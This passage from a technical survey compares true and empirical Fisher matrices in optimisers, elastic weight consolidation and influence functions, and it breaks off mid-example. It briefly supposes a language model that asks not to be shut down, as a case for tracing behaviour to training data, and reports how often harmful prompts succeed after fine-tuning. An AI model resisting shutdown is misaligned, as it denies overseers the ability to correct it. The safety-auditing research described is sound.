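A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, shows the same contrast between large and small curvatures. In *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers*, Liu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to classify the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences. For three weight matrices in its second layer, they compared the Hessian with the second moment of 200 gradients, each averaged over a batch of examples. Their overlap score is 1 if two sets of directions span the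 same subspace and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The five leading directions of the two matrices overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, both after 100 steps and after 1,000. Directions 180 to 200 overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.11. If each weight matrix is 64 × 64, two random sets of 21 directions would overlap by about 0.07, so this was hardly better than chance. Sampling error probably contributed to the low overlap, since 200 gradients can produce at most 200 directions and these were the last 21.

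Liu and colleagues then designed an optimiser that uses the second moment only in its leading directions and treats the rest alike. On a larger transformer, it reached the target loss in 1,003 steps, while the corresponding method that used every direction took 1,127. This suggests that tools that identify the most sensitive directions would benefit more from a gradient second moment than tools that invert it.

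### The improved empirical Fisher

For larger models, researchers can compare the updates that the matrices produce, because a program can multiply the true Fisher by a vector without ever storing the matrix. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, scored an update $\Delta$ by

$$\gamma(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{\Delta^\top F \Delta}}{\lvert \Delta^\top \nabla L\rvert} ,$$

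which is the change in the model's predictions per unit of loss reduction. The natural gradient, which uses the true Fisher, has the lowest possible score. They tested 15 fine-tuning tasks, 14 with the language model T5-base and one with an image transformer. In each task they trained only a small set of added parameters, which kept the exact updates affordable.

With almost no damping, updates from the empirical Fisher scored worse than plain gradient descent on most tasks and at most stages of training. A sampled Fisher, which draws one label per example from the model's predictions, usually did better than the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher's quality fell as gradient norms became more unequal across examples during training.

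This happens because the empirical-Fisher update lowers every example's loss by the same amount when there are fewer examples than weights and little damping. An example that the model already fits well has a tiny gradient, so lowering its loss by that amount takes a long step along the gradient. Well-fitted examples therefore dominate the update, which uses the inverse of the matrix, even though poorly fitted examples dominate the matrix itself.

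Wu and colleagues remove this effect by dividing each example's contribution by its squared residual. In the earlier notation, where $u_n = J_n^\top r_n/\lVert r_n\rVert$, their improved empirical Fisher is, up to a constant,

$$\tilde F^{*} = \frac1N\sum_n u_n u_n^\top .$$

The loss reduction on each example is then proportional to its squared residual, so the update no longer forces improvement on examples that need none. For regression with a single output, $u_n$ is the output's gradient up to its sign, and the improved matrix equals the true Fisher exactly. It takes little more computation than the ordinary empirical Fisher, because the same computation already produces the residuals.

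The improved version scored better than both the empirical and the sampled Fisher at most stages of training on all tasks. It also did better as an optimiser, as the average test scores show:

| Method | T5, trained prompts | T5, low-rank adapters | Image transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 48.1 | 63.1 | 31.0 |
| Sampled Fisher | 69.7 | 76.5 | 92.8 |
| Improved empirical Fisher | 79.3 | 79.3 | 94.3 |
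| Plain gradient descent | 67.4 | 77.3 | 91.3 |
| Tuned standard optimiser | 77.1 | 80.1 | 93.9 |

In classification, though, the improved matrix still differs from the true Fisher. For example, a two-class model with one output score might predict one example correctly with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.5. If the gradient of the output score is equally large for both, the confident example gets 1/25 the weight of the uncertain one in the true Fisher and 1/2,500 in the empirical Fisher. The improved matrix weights them equally, so it overcorrects, giving the confident example 25 times the relative weight it has in the true Fisher. It also still uses only the observed labels, so each example contributes a single direction, while an example in the true Fisher of a softmax classifier can contribute up to one fewer than the number of classes.

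Equal weighting may even be preferable for protecting old skills. Wiest tested this by using the improved matrix in elastic weight consolidation. Removing the residual weighting, with no other change, raised accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet-R by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Damping needs care here too, because the code divides by the squared residual plus a small constant. Examples whose squared residuals are far below that constant are all divided by nearly the same number, so the original weighting returns among them.

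### What the diagonal leaves out

Most importance scores have a further error that would remain even with perfect labels. They keep only the matrix's diagonal, which assigns a value to each weight but ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the curvature of a two-weight model is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

If the first weight rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, the correct penalty is $\tfrac12(1 + 1 - 2\times0.99) = 0.01$. The diagonal approximation gives $\tfrac12(1+1) = 1$, which is 100 times too large. If both weights rise by 1, the correct penalty is 1.99. The diagonal approximation again gives 1, about half the correct value, so no single penalty strength can correct both errors.

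Two weights behave like this if they multiply nearly identical inputs, because one can then compensate for the other. If both weights equal 1, deleting the first while keeping the second fixed raises the loss by 0.5. If the second can adjust, the loss rises by only 0.01. The diagonal would rate both weights as important, although the model's output depends almost entirely on their sum.

This error affects the true and empirical Fisher alike, and it can be larger than the difference between them. Layer-by-layer factorisations such as K-FAC retain interactions within a layer but rely on other assumptions. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), the factorised form is exact for an output layer if the layer's inputs are independent of the output errors.

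### Squaring the average of a batch

Deep-learning software normally returns the average gradient of a batch, not the gradient of each example. Programmers often square this average because it is convenient, although the empirical Fisher requires squaring first and averaging afterwards. For a batch of $B$ independently drawn examples, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar g\,\bar g^\top\big] = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma + \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top ,$$

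where $\bar g$ is the batch's average gradient and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the individual gradients. The empirical Fisher is $\Sigma + \nabla L\,\nabla L^\top$, so batching shrinks the first term by the batch size and leaves the second unchanged.

At a minimum of the loss on the same data, $\nabla L$ is zero and the whole matrix shrinks by a factor of $B$, which is easy to correct. When $\nabla L$ is not zero, batching can reverse the ranking of two weights. Suppose the gradients for one weight have mean 0 and variance 1 across examples, and those for another weight are always 0.1. Their empirical Fisher values are 1 and 0.01. With batches of 128, the expected values are 0.0078 and 0.01, so the second weight now ranks higher. The risk is greatest when a tool scores a model on data the model was not trained on, such as a separate set of safety prompts, because the average gradient there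 need not be near zero.

Sampling the labels from the model removes the second term, because the gradients at sampled labels average to zero for every input, whether or not training has converged. Multiplying the squared batch-average gradient by $B$ therefore gives the true Fisher on average. Li and colleagues point out that this correction does not work with observed labels.

van de Ven measured the effect of batching in elastic weight consolidation on two image benchmarks. With batches of 128, the best penalty strength on Split MNIST, a sequence of digit-recognition tasks, was orders of magnitude larger than with the exact Fisher. After tuning, however, batching made almost no difference to the empirical Fisher. Accuracy was 99.11% with it and 99.12% without it on Split MNIST, and 83.38% and 83.28% on the harder Split CIFAR-10. A researcher who copied a penalty strength from a paper with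 a different implementation could still conclude that the method fails.

### Reusing an optimiser's squared gradients

Li and colleagues took their importance scores from the running averages of squared batch gradients that the Adam optimiser stores during training. In their experiments, loading these values took less than a second, while computing the empirical Fisher separately took about 21 minutes for elastic weight consolidation and about eight hours for merging eight language models.

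These values contain the batching error and a second error, because they average gradients from many different versions of the model. With the usual decay setting of 0.999, about 63% of the average comes from the last 1,000 steps. Merging worked less well when the fine-tuned models had not finished training, probably because the average did not yet cover enough steps.

To separate these errors, Li and colleagues varied the calculation on Split CIFAR-100, a sequence of ten image-classification tasks:

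| Importance score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Separately computed empirical Fisher | 75.96 |
| Adam's values, rescaled | 75.30 |
| Adam's values, not rescaled | 61.53 |
| Adam's values with a decay setting of 0.95, a much shorter memory | 72.80 |
| Squared sum of gradients, computed after training | 75.38 |

The wrong scale did far more damage than the old gradients or the batching. Li and colleagues found the scaling factor by experiment, without a formal derivation, and offer it as a starting point for tuning. Pruning needs no rescaling, and with Adam's values it worked slightly worse than with the empirical Fisher but much better than pruning at random.

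### Too few gradients

A matrix built from a few hundred gradients has no curvature in most directions. This can easily happen with language models when one takes a single gradient for each sequence instead of one for each token. With 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, that gives 256 gradients instead of more than 500,000.

Kalle and colleagues compared methods that use a Fisher matrix to compress language models. Each method replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones, and the Fisher determines which errors matter most. The results below are perplexities, which measure how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. They are for Llama 3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, with 90% of the parameters in the compressed layers retained. The matrices were computed on text from WikiText-2, and Penn Treebank is a different text collection.

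| Matrix | Labels | WikiText-2 | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (uncompressed model) | – | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| Diagonal | Observed | 42.1 | 69.8 |
| Factorised, from sequence gradients | Observed | 2,570 | 8,492 |
| Factorised, from token statistics | Observed | 8.8 | 32.6 |
| Factorised, from random probes | Model's own | 8.3 | 27.1 |

Switching from sequence gradients to token statistics improved the result far more than switching labels did. Kalle and colleagues attribute the weakness of the sequence-level method to its low rank. Other differences may have contributed, since only the bottom two methods in the table share the same regularisation and rank allocation. The sequence-level matrix also did worse than the diagonal on all three models tested at this compression level. Estimating interactions from too few gradients can evidently be worse than ignoring them, as a diagonal does,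 because a diagonal requires only one number per weight.

Using the model's own labels appeared to help less, and less consistently. At the same compression level, it reduced perplexity on WikiText-2 by 2% to 6% across the three models. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell for Llama 3-8B and Mistral-7B but rose from 28.0 to 29.1 for Qwen3-8B.

### How damping hides a difference

Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, the inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ in all directions, so the matrix hardly affects the result.

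If the true Fisher in some direction is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001, their ratio is 99. Adding damping of 0.001 raises the values to 0.0109 and 0.0011, which reduces the ratio to about 10. Damping of 0.1 raises them to 0.1099 and 0.1001, which differ by only 10%. In an experiment with the larger constant, the two matrices would appear to work equally well, although their undamped values differ by a factor of 99.

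Wu and colleagues observed this sensitivity in their fine-tuning tasks. With well-chosen damping, the empirical Fisher could produce better updates than plain gradient descent, and the sampled Fisher could match the improved version. The best damping constant varied greatly between tasks and stages of training, but the improved version worked well with any damping close to zero.

Using the same constant for both matrices makes the comparison unfair if they differ in magnitude, because it damps the smaller one more heavily. Penalties that multiply by the matrix have a similar problem. If a program adds a large enough constant to every importance value, the penalty ties all weights equally to their old values, and the Fisher no longer matters.

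### Comparisons that change only the labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, an experiment has to compute both matrices on the same inputs, with the same approximation, and average exactly over the model's labels. It should also tune the damping or penalty strength separately for each. Published comparisons vary in how closely they meet these conditions:

| Comparison | Do the labels differ? | What else differs |
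|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, true and empirical Fisher | Yes | Nothing |
| Kunstner and colleagues, optimisation of linear models | Yes | Separately tuned step size and damping |
| van de Ven, exact and empirical Fisher | Yes | Separately tuned penalty strength |
| Wu and colleagues, sampled and empirical Fisher | Yes | Random noise from the sampled labels |
| Kalle and colleagues, the two factorised methods with shared settings | Yes | The way of estimating the matrix |
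| Liu and colleagues, Hessian and gradient second moment | No | Type of matrix, batching, number of gradients |
| Li and colleagues, empirical Fisher and Adam's values | No | Batching and old gradients |
| Wiest, empirical Fisher and its improved version | No | Residual weighting |

The comparisons in the first three rows isolate the effect of the labels, but they use linear models or small image networks. Wu and colleagues found large differences because they inverted the matrix with almost no damping, which magnifies errors in small curvatures. Those differences may not carry over to a tool that only ranks weights. Among comparisons at the scale of billions of parameters, the one by Kalle and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of the labels, but part of its modest difference may be due to the estimation method.

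## Does elastic weight consolidation protect the wrong weights?

A neural network that learns a new task usually gets worse at its old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Training on old and new data together prevents it, but a developer may no longer have the old data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs only each weight's final value and importance from the old task. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes the EWC penalty as a spring that pulls each weight back towards its old value and is stiffer for more important weights. If the importance values come from the empirical Fisher, the penalty on some weights can be far too weak. In experiments, however, this has often reduced accuracy less than the theory suggests.

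### From Bayes' rule to a curvature penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues start from the probability of the weights given the data. If the old dataset $D_A$ and the new dataset $D_B$ are independent, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A) - \log p(D_B) .$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the summed loss on the new task, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information about the old task is therefore in the middle term, the posterior distribution of the weights after the old task.

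Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a deep network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights $\hat\theta$. This amounts to expanding the log-posterior to second order around its peak, where the slope is zero. With a flat prior and $N_A$ old examples, the result is

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{N_A}{2}\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta) ,$$

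where $H$ is the Hessian of the average old loss. Keeping only the diagonal and dividing by the number of new examples, $N_B$, turns the problem into minimising

$$L_B(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i H_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\hat\theta_i)^2, \qquad \lambda = N_A/N_B .$$

In practice, researchers tune $\lambda$ instead of using this value. According to the derivation, the importance values should still be the curvature of the old loss at the trained weights.

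Kirkpatrick and colleagues replace the Hessian with the Fisher matrix because the Fisher equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, requires only first derivatives, and is never negative. The empirical Fisher shares the last two properties, but it equals the second derivative only if the model is calibrated on the old data.

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" tested EWC on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. A penalty that held all weights equally limited the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the next task properly. EWC holds weights more firmly when it estimates them to be more important, and with it the network learned the new task and kept the old one.

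Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the importance values directly by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play a video game. Noise that was larger on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise of equal size on all weights, so the Fisher diagonal carried information about importance. But noise confined to weights with a Fisher value of zero, which should have done no harm, did as much as the noise scaled according to the Fisher values. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant. A value of zero means only that a tiny change to the weight leaves the predictions unchanged on the inputs sampled. A larger change can still alter the predictions, and so can a tiny change on other inputs.

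### Weak springs where the model is confident

The empirical Fisher makes this overconfidence worse. If the new task's loss has a constant gradient of size $g$ with respect to a weight, the weight settles where the penalty's gradient balances it, at a distance of $g/(\lambda F_{ii})$ from its old value. An importance value that is 100 times too small therefore lets the weight move 100 times too far.

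Take two weights in a chatbot that has learned its refusals well. One affects whether a reply begins as a refusal, and the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.999. The other affects the wording, where the recorded choice has a probability of 0.9. If we treat each as a two-way choice with equal output gradients, the importance values are:

| Weight | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Correction needed |
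|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | × 999 |
| Wording | 0.09 | 0.01 | × 9 |

A larger $\lambda$ cannot fully repair the penalty, because the two values are too small by different factors. Multiplying $\lambda$ by 9 corrects the penalty on the wording weight but leaves the penalty on the refusal weight 111 times too weak. Multiplying it by 999 corrects the penalty on the refusal weight but makes the penalty on the wording weight 111 times too strong, which leaves the model less room to learn the new task.

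The true Fisher also gives the refusal weight a low value, because the loss is flat around a confident prediction, but the loss steepens farther away. An edit that lowers the probability of refusing from 0.999 to 0.5 reduces the model's score by about 6.9 and raises the loss by 0.69. The quadratic penalty predicts an increase of only 0.024 with the true Fisher and 0.000024 with the empirical one. This gap may justify protecting confident behaviour more strongly than even the true Fisher would.

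Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, trained a network on three manufacturing batches of battery cells in turn, using EWC to retain what it had learned from earlier batches. When they computed the squared gradients after convergence, the EWC penalty was only about a ten-thousandth of the data loss and had no effect. They instead computed the gradients at the tenth pass through the data, while the errors were still large.

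This made the penalty active, but it combined importance values from a partly trained network with the weights of the finished one. The true Fisher would have avoided the problem, because the loss was squared error. Lim and See also kept $\lambda$ at 0.4 throughout, although a larger value might have made the original penalty active too. Even with the earlier gradients, the errors were 3.3 times those of a network trained on all the batches together.

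### Five ways of computing the penalty

If weak springs were a serious problem in general, EWC should work much better with the true Fisher. van de Ven tested this on two benchmarks, each of which divides ten image classes into five tasks of two classes. The network had a separate output layer for each task, and its final accuracy was the average over all five. The table gives means and standard errors over 30 random seeds, using the best $\lambda$ for each method:

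| Fisher estimate | Labels used | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All classes, weighted by the model's probabilities | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 |
| Exact, on 500 images per task | All classes, weighted by the model's probabilities | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 |
| Sampled | One per image, drawn from the model | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 |
| Empirical | Observed | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 |
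| Batched | Observed, with gradients combined before squaring | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 |
| No penalty | – | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 |

On Split MNIST, the choice of Fisher computation did not affect the best accuracy. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact Fisher beat the empirical one by 1.63 percentage points. The evidence for this advantage is weaker than van de Ven's description of it as substantial suggests. If the runs were independent, the gap is about 1.6 combined standard errors, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. If the methods shared seeds, a paired comparison might be more precise. The gap is also small compared with the 13.75 points that the empirical Fisher gained over no penalty.

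Each network was trained on its CIFAR-10 images about 50 times, so its predictions should be confident enough for the two matrices to differ greatly. Tuning $\lambda$ probably hid much of this difference. The best $\lambda$ varied widely between methods, as one would expect if much of the error was uniform shrinkage. Both matrices also contain the same output gradients, so weights that strongly affect the output tend to score highly in both.

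The sampled-label result suggests that noise matters as well as bias. Sampling gives the true Fisher on average, yet it scored 1.14 points below the exact calculation. A sample can miss the rare, surprising labels that make up most of the total, while the exact calculation includes them for every image. This may be why the exact version did well with only 500 of the 10,000 images in each task, although these differences could also be due to chance.

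van de Ven makes three recommendations. Authors should describe how they computed the Fisher. They should not copy a penalty strength from another paper. And they should compute the Fisher exactly where possible, using fewer examples if the cost is too high. The last recommendation is easier to follow with two classes than with a language model, where an exact average covers every token in the vocabulary.

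### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, try to restore the missing importance directly. Their method, EWC-DR, changes the sign of the network's scores (its logits, $z_k$) before computing the squared gradients:

$$\tilde p_k = \frac{e^{-z_k}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j}} .$$

When the network confidently predicts the correct class, the reversed probability of that class is close to zero, so its residual, $1-\tilde p_c$, is close to one and the gradient no longer vanishes. The reversal applies only while the program measures importance, so it does not affect the network's predictions.

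They tested the method in a harder setting than van de Ven's, with one output layer for all classes and no stored examples. The networks learned half of the classes first and the rest in five equal steps. Final accuracies, averaged over three runs, were:

| Benchmark | EWC (%) | Memory Aware Synapses (%) | EWC-DR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 14.61 | 35.37 | 50.23 |
| ImageNet-Subset | 11.44 | 21.06 | 66.18 |
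| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.74 | 25.53 | 38.24 |

EWC-DR also helped a model that learned four image-and-text tasks in sequence. By the end, the model had lost 91% of its gain on the second task when trained with EWC, but only 27% with EWC-DR. It learned new tasks equally well with both methods.

The gains are large, but they may come partly from a stronger penalty. A network that classified only the last group of classes correctly would score 10%, so ordinary EWC protected almost nothing. For images of one CIFAR-100 class, the importance values of the output weights for that class summed to 0.219 under EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR. With the same $\lambda$, the penalty on those weights would be 189 times weaker under EWC. Liu and Chang report EWC-DR's performance for $\lambda$ between 1,000 and 50,000, but give no such sweep for EWC.

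Wiest compared the methods after tuning $\lambda$ for each. EWC then beat EWC-DR on ImageNet-R (59.8% to 56.9%) and tied with it on a series of language tasks. On a segmentation benchmark, where the network labels every pixel, EWC scored 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.2% without a penalty, while EWC-DR reached 30.8%. A stronger penalty can therefore replace logit reversal in some settings but not in others.

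Does logit reversal estimate any Fisher at all? For the original model, it does not. In a two-class model that gives the observed label probability $p$, the reversed probability is $1-p$ and the squared residual is $p^2$. The example's weight in each matrix is then:

| Probability of the observed label | True Fisher, $p(1-p)$ | Empirical Fisher, $(1-p)^2$ | Logit reversal, $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
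| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |

EWC-DR uses the empirical Fisher of a different model, whose predictions are the reverse of the real ones. As confidence in a correct label rises from 0.5 to 1, the true Fisher falls towards zero but the reversed value rises towards one. For well-fitted examples, the method therefore measures roughly how much each weight changes the network's score, regardless of the curvature of the loss. Protecting the weights that change the score most may be sensible, since the loss is flat only near a confident prediction. Examples whose labels the model gives a low probability also contribute little to the measure.

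With many classes, the reversed probabilities of the wrong classes must add up to nearly one when the correct class has almost no reversed probability. They are all small only if many wrong classes share that total. Liu and Chang argue that the wrong classes contribute little because their reversed probabilities stay small, but if one class has a much lower score than the others, it receives most of the reversed probability, and the penalty also protects the weights behind that score.

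### Importance from outputs alone

Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) uses no labels. It measures a weight's importance by taking the derivative of the size of the network's output vector with respect to that weight, then averaging the absolute value over the data. *Memory Aware Synapses* (2017) points out that one can apply the method to any trained network and any set of inputs. Since the formula contains no residual, a weight's importance doesn't vanish when the network fits its examples well.

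Liu and Chang object that MAS can protect irrelevant weights. A class with a large negative score contributes a lot to the size of the output vector, even if its probability is practically zero and would stay near zero after a moderate change.

MAS is more closely related to EWC than its formula suggests. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020) presents theory and experiments indicating that MAS approximates the square root of the Fisher. Taking the square root preserves the ranking of the weights but shrinks the ratios between their importance values, so a ratio of 10,000 becomes 100. This could make MAS less prone to leaving some weights almost free to change.

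MAS does not consistently outperform EWC, however. It scored well above EWC in the table of Liu and Chang's results, but 18 percentage points below it in Wiest's main test on ImageNet-R. In *Affect and Effect*, the study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, EWC was more accurate on one dataset (44.0% against 42.1%) and MAS on the other (59.4% against 58.1%). Accuracy without a penalty was 38.8% on the first dataset and 57.6% on the second.

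### Preserving each example's loss

The derivation behind Wiest's defence of the empirical Fisher is short. Let $\ell_n$ be the loss on old example $n$, and let the weights change by $\delta$. A natural penalty is the average squared change in these losses. To first order, the change on example $n$ is $\nabla\ell_n^\top\delta$, so the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big(\nabla\ell_n^\top\delta\big)^2 = \delta^\top\Big(\frac1N\sum_n \nabla\ell_n\nabla\ell_n^\top\Big)\delta = \delta^\top\tilde F\,\delta .$$

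Observed labels are the right choice here, because the loss to be preserved is the loss on those labels.

The argument is valid, but its goal differs from that of the Bayesian derivation. It penalises a fall in an old example's loss as much as a rise. It also relies on a first-order expansion, which fails for confident examples once the weights move far. Under the first-order formula, lowering the score by 6.9 in the refusal example would raise the loss by 0.0069, but the actual increase is 100 times larger. The identity holds for the full matrix, but nearly all implementations keep only the diagonal.

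Wiest therefore proposes to preserve the network's outputs instead. For each example, the outputs that give the same loss form a surface, and the new penalty is the squared distance the output moves from that surface. If the output moves by $\Delta z$, the distance is approximately $\lvert r_n^\top\Delta z\rvert/\lVert r_n\rVert$, where $r_n$ is the residual. Dividing by the residual's length leads to the improved empirical Fisher, and Wiest calls the method improved elastic weight consolidation (IEWC).

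To test it, Wiest fixed the candidate values of $\lambda$ in advance, chose among them on validation data and used the test data once. On ImageNet-R, an image transformer learned ten tasks of 20 classes, in ten different class orders. On TRACE, a language model with three billion parameters learned three text tasks, in all six orders with two seeds each. The final averages were:

| Penalty | ImageNet-R (%) | TRACE (%) |
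|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | 56.97 |
| Empirical Fisher | 64.16 | 57.03 |
| True Fisher, with one sampled label | 64.77 | 57.58 |
| IEWC | 66.16 | 56.92 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 46.02 | 56.50 |
| None, but trained on all tasks together | 81.99 | 63.91 |

IEWC's two-point gain over the empirical Fisher on ImageNet-R comes from redistributing importance among the weights. Wiest rescaled every method's importance values to an average of one, so a uniformly weak penalty cannot explain the gain. Switching to the true Fisher gained only 0.61 points over the empirical Fisher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.44. The estimate of the true Fisher used one sampled label for each of 128 images per task, so it may have missed most of the low-probability labels that dominate the true Fisher, and an exact average over labels might have done better.

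On ImageNet-R, every version of EWC performed best at the largest $\lambda$ tested, and Wiest did not try larger values. With stronger penalties, the gap between IEWC and the empirical Fisher could have been smaller or larger.

The TRACE results are weak evidence about which importance values are best, because none of the penalties had much effect on the score. The empirical Fisher improved it by 0.06 points over no penalty, while joint training improved it by nearly seven. The difference between IEWC and the empirical Fisher was −0.11 points, with an interval from −1.48 to 1.27. The obstacle on this benchmark was apparently something all the penalties shared. They all stored a single number per weight, measured once at the end of each task.

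One possible problem with elastic weight consolidation is that its diagonal penalty ignores interactions between weights. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) includes some of these interactions in the penalty and reports considerably higher accuracy than diagonal methods, especially on long sequences of tasks.

Label errors make the choice of matrix matter more. Wiest trained networks on CIFAR-100 with some of the training labels changed at random and tested them on correct labels. EWC, EWC-DR and IEWC reached 56.2%, 59.3% and 59.8% accuracy with no labels changed, and 27.7%, 46.0% and 53.2% with a quarter changed. This fits Wiest's smaller experiment, in which mislabelled examples dominated the empirical Fisher.

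### Keeping safety training intact

Developers already use EWC with squared loss gradients in safety work. *Act on What You See* (2026) trains a robot to move considerately among people, then trains it to slow down or stop before a collision. An EWC penalty is meant to prevent the second stage from erasing what the robot learned in the first. The paper computes importance from the loss on safe scenes, so the considerate behaviour that the robot has learned best may receive the least protection.

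More often, the aim is to preserve a language model's refusals while a customer trains it on other data. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several methods on Llama 2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. They first trained it to refuse harmful requests and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded afterwards, with the score on the new task in brackets:

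| Method | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8) | 46.4% (20.7) |
| EWC | 44.8% (23.8) | 8.7% (8.5) |
| Matching the old model's internal activations on the new data | 2.7% (20.4) | 4.3% (18.9) |
| Replaying stored safety prompts with the old model's outputs | 0.5% (22.0) | 0.5% (18.9) |

EWC was too weak to preserve the refusals during mathematics training, yet it more than halved the programming score. Uneven importance values could produce this pattern, but so could a poor choice of $\lambda$. Alssum and colleagues do not specify which labels they used for the Fisher or how strong the penalty was, so we cannot tell from their experiment which explanation is correct.

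Replay worked far better and needed only 250 stored prompts for the mathematics task. When 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time with replay, whereas matching activations failed in 55.6% of cases. A company that fine-tunes its own model normally still has its safety data, so it has little reason to rely on EWC alone.

EWC remains useful if the safety data is unavailable later, but its default form is poorly suited to refusals that a model has learned almost perfectly. A developer can average over the model's own labels or remove the residual weighting, and should tune $\lambda$ again after either change. Comparing the penalty's gradient with the new task's gradient during training is also worthwhile, because a penalty like the one in the battery study can be inactive without causing a visible error.

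The final test should cover both the refusals and the new skill. In *Affect and Effect*, stronger penalties reduced forgetting partly because the networks had learned less in the first place. Likewise, a model may still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning only because the penalty stopped it from learning much.

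## Do influence functions blame different training examples?

Influence functions estimate how much a model's output depends on each training example, and the calculation divides by the curvature. Using the empirical Fisher as the curvature can reverse a ranking of training examples, because the empirical Fisher is smallest where the model fits its examples best. In a comparison on a small language model, however, the true and empirical Fisher produced almost the same ranking.

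The method comes from 1970s statistics. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to language models with about 50 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. *Influence functions*, an explainer on that work, gives an example of why safety researchers want such a tool. A model that asks not to be shut down may be imitating stories in which AIs make this request, or it may have learned more generally that avoiding shutdown helps it reach its goals. The most influential training texts should be stories of that kind in the first case, and more varied texts that resemble the request less in the second.

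If a few documents account for a behaviour, a developer may be able to correct it by removing them, but this will not work if the influence is spread thinly over many loosely related texts. Grosse and colleagues found that the influential texts for larger models tended to share fewer words with the query, which suggests broader generalisation. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) report in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that more recent work also uses influence functions to select fine-tuning data and to trace undesired behaviour to training examples.

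### Deriving the formula

Let $\ell_n(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $n$, and $L(\theta)$ the average loss over all $N$ examples. Suppose we add $\epsilon\,\ell_n$ to the average loss and retrain until the weights reach the new minimum, $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$. The gradient there is zero:

$$\nabla L\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_n\big(\hat\theta(\epsilon)\big) = 0 .$$

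Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ and setting $\epsilon$ to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell_n = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_n .$$

Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, which moves the weights by about $\tfrac1N H^{-1}\nabla\ell_n$. An auditor usually cares about some measurement $m(\theta)$, such as the log-probability of a worrying reply. If $q = \nabla m$ is its gradient, called the query gradient, then removing the example changes the measurement by about

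$$\frac1N\, q^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell_n .$$

The influence score is this expression without the factor $1/N$. If the score is strongly negative, removing the example would make the reply less likely, so the example supports the reply.

Replacing the Hessian with a Fisher matrix changes only the middle factor in the influence formula, and that factor is the same for every training example. The ranking of training examples can therefore change only if the Fisher matrix is off from the Hessian by different factors in different directions.

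### A reversed ranking

In a simple example, a model has two weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and is trained on 100 examples from group A and 100 from group B. It predicts $\theta_A$ for every example in group A and $\theta_B$ for every example in group B. With squared error, the best value of each weight is the average target in its group. In group A, half the targets lie 0.1 above the average and half lie 0.1 below. The targets in group B are split the same way, but lie 1 from their average. The query gradient is 0.2 for $\theta_A$ and 1 for $\theta_B$.

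Each weight has an output gradient of 1 on half of the examples, so the true Fisher, which equals the Hessian in this model, is 0.5 for both weights. The empirical Fisher also multiplies each squared output gradient by the squared residual, which gives 0.005 for $\theta_A$ and 0.5 for $\theta_B$. The table shows the scores of one example from each group, both with targets below the average. Each score is the query gradient times the residual, divided by the curvature plus any damping.

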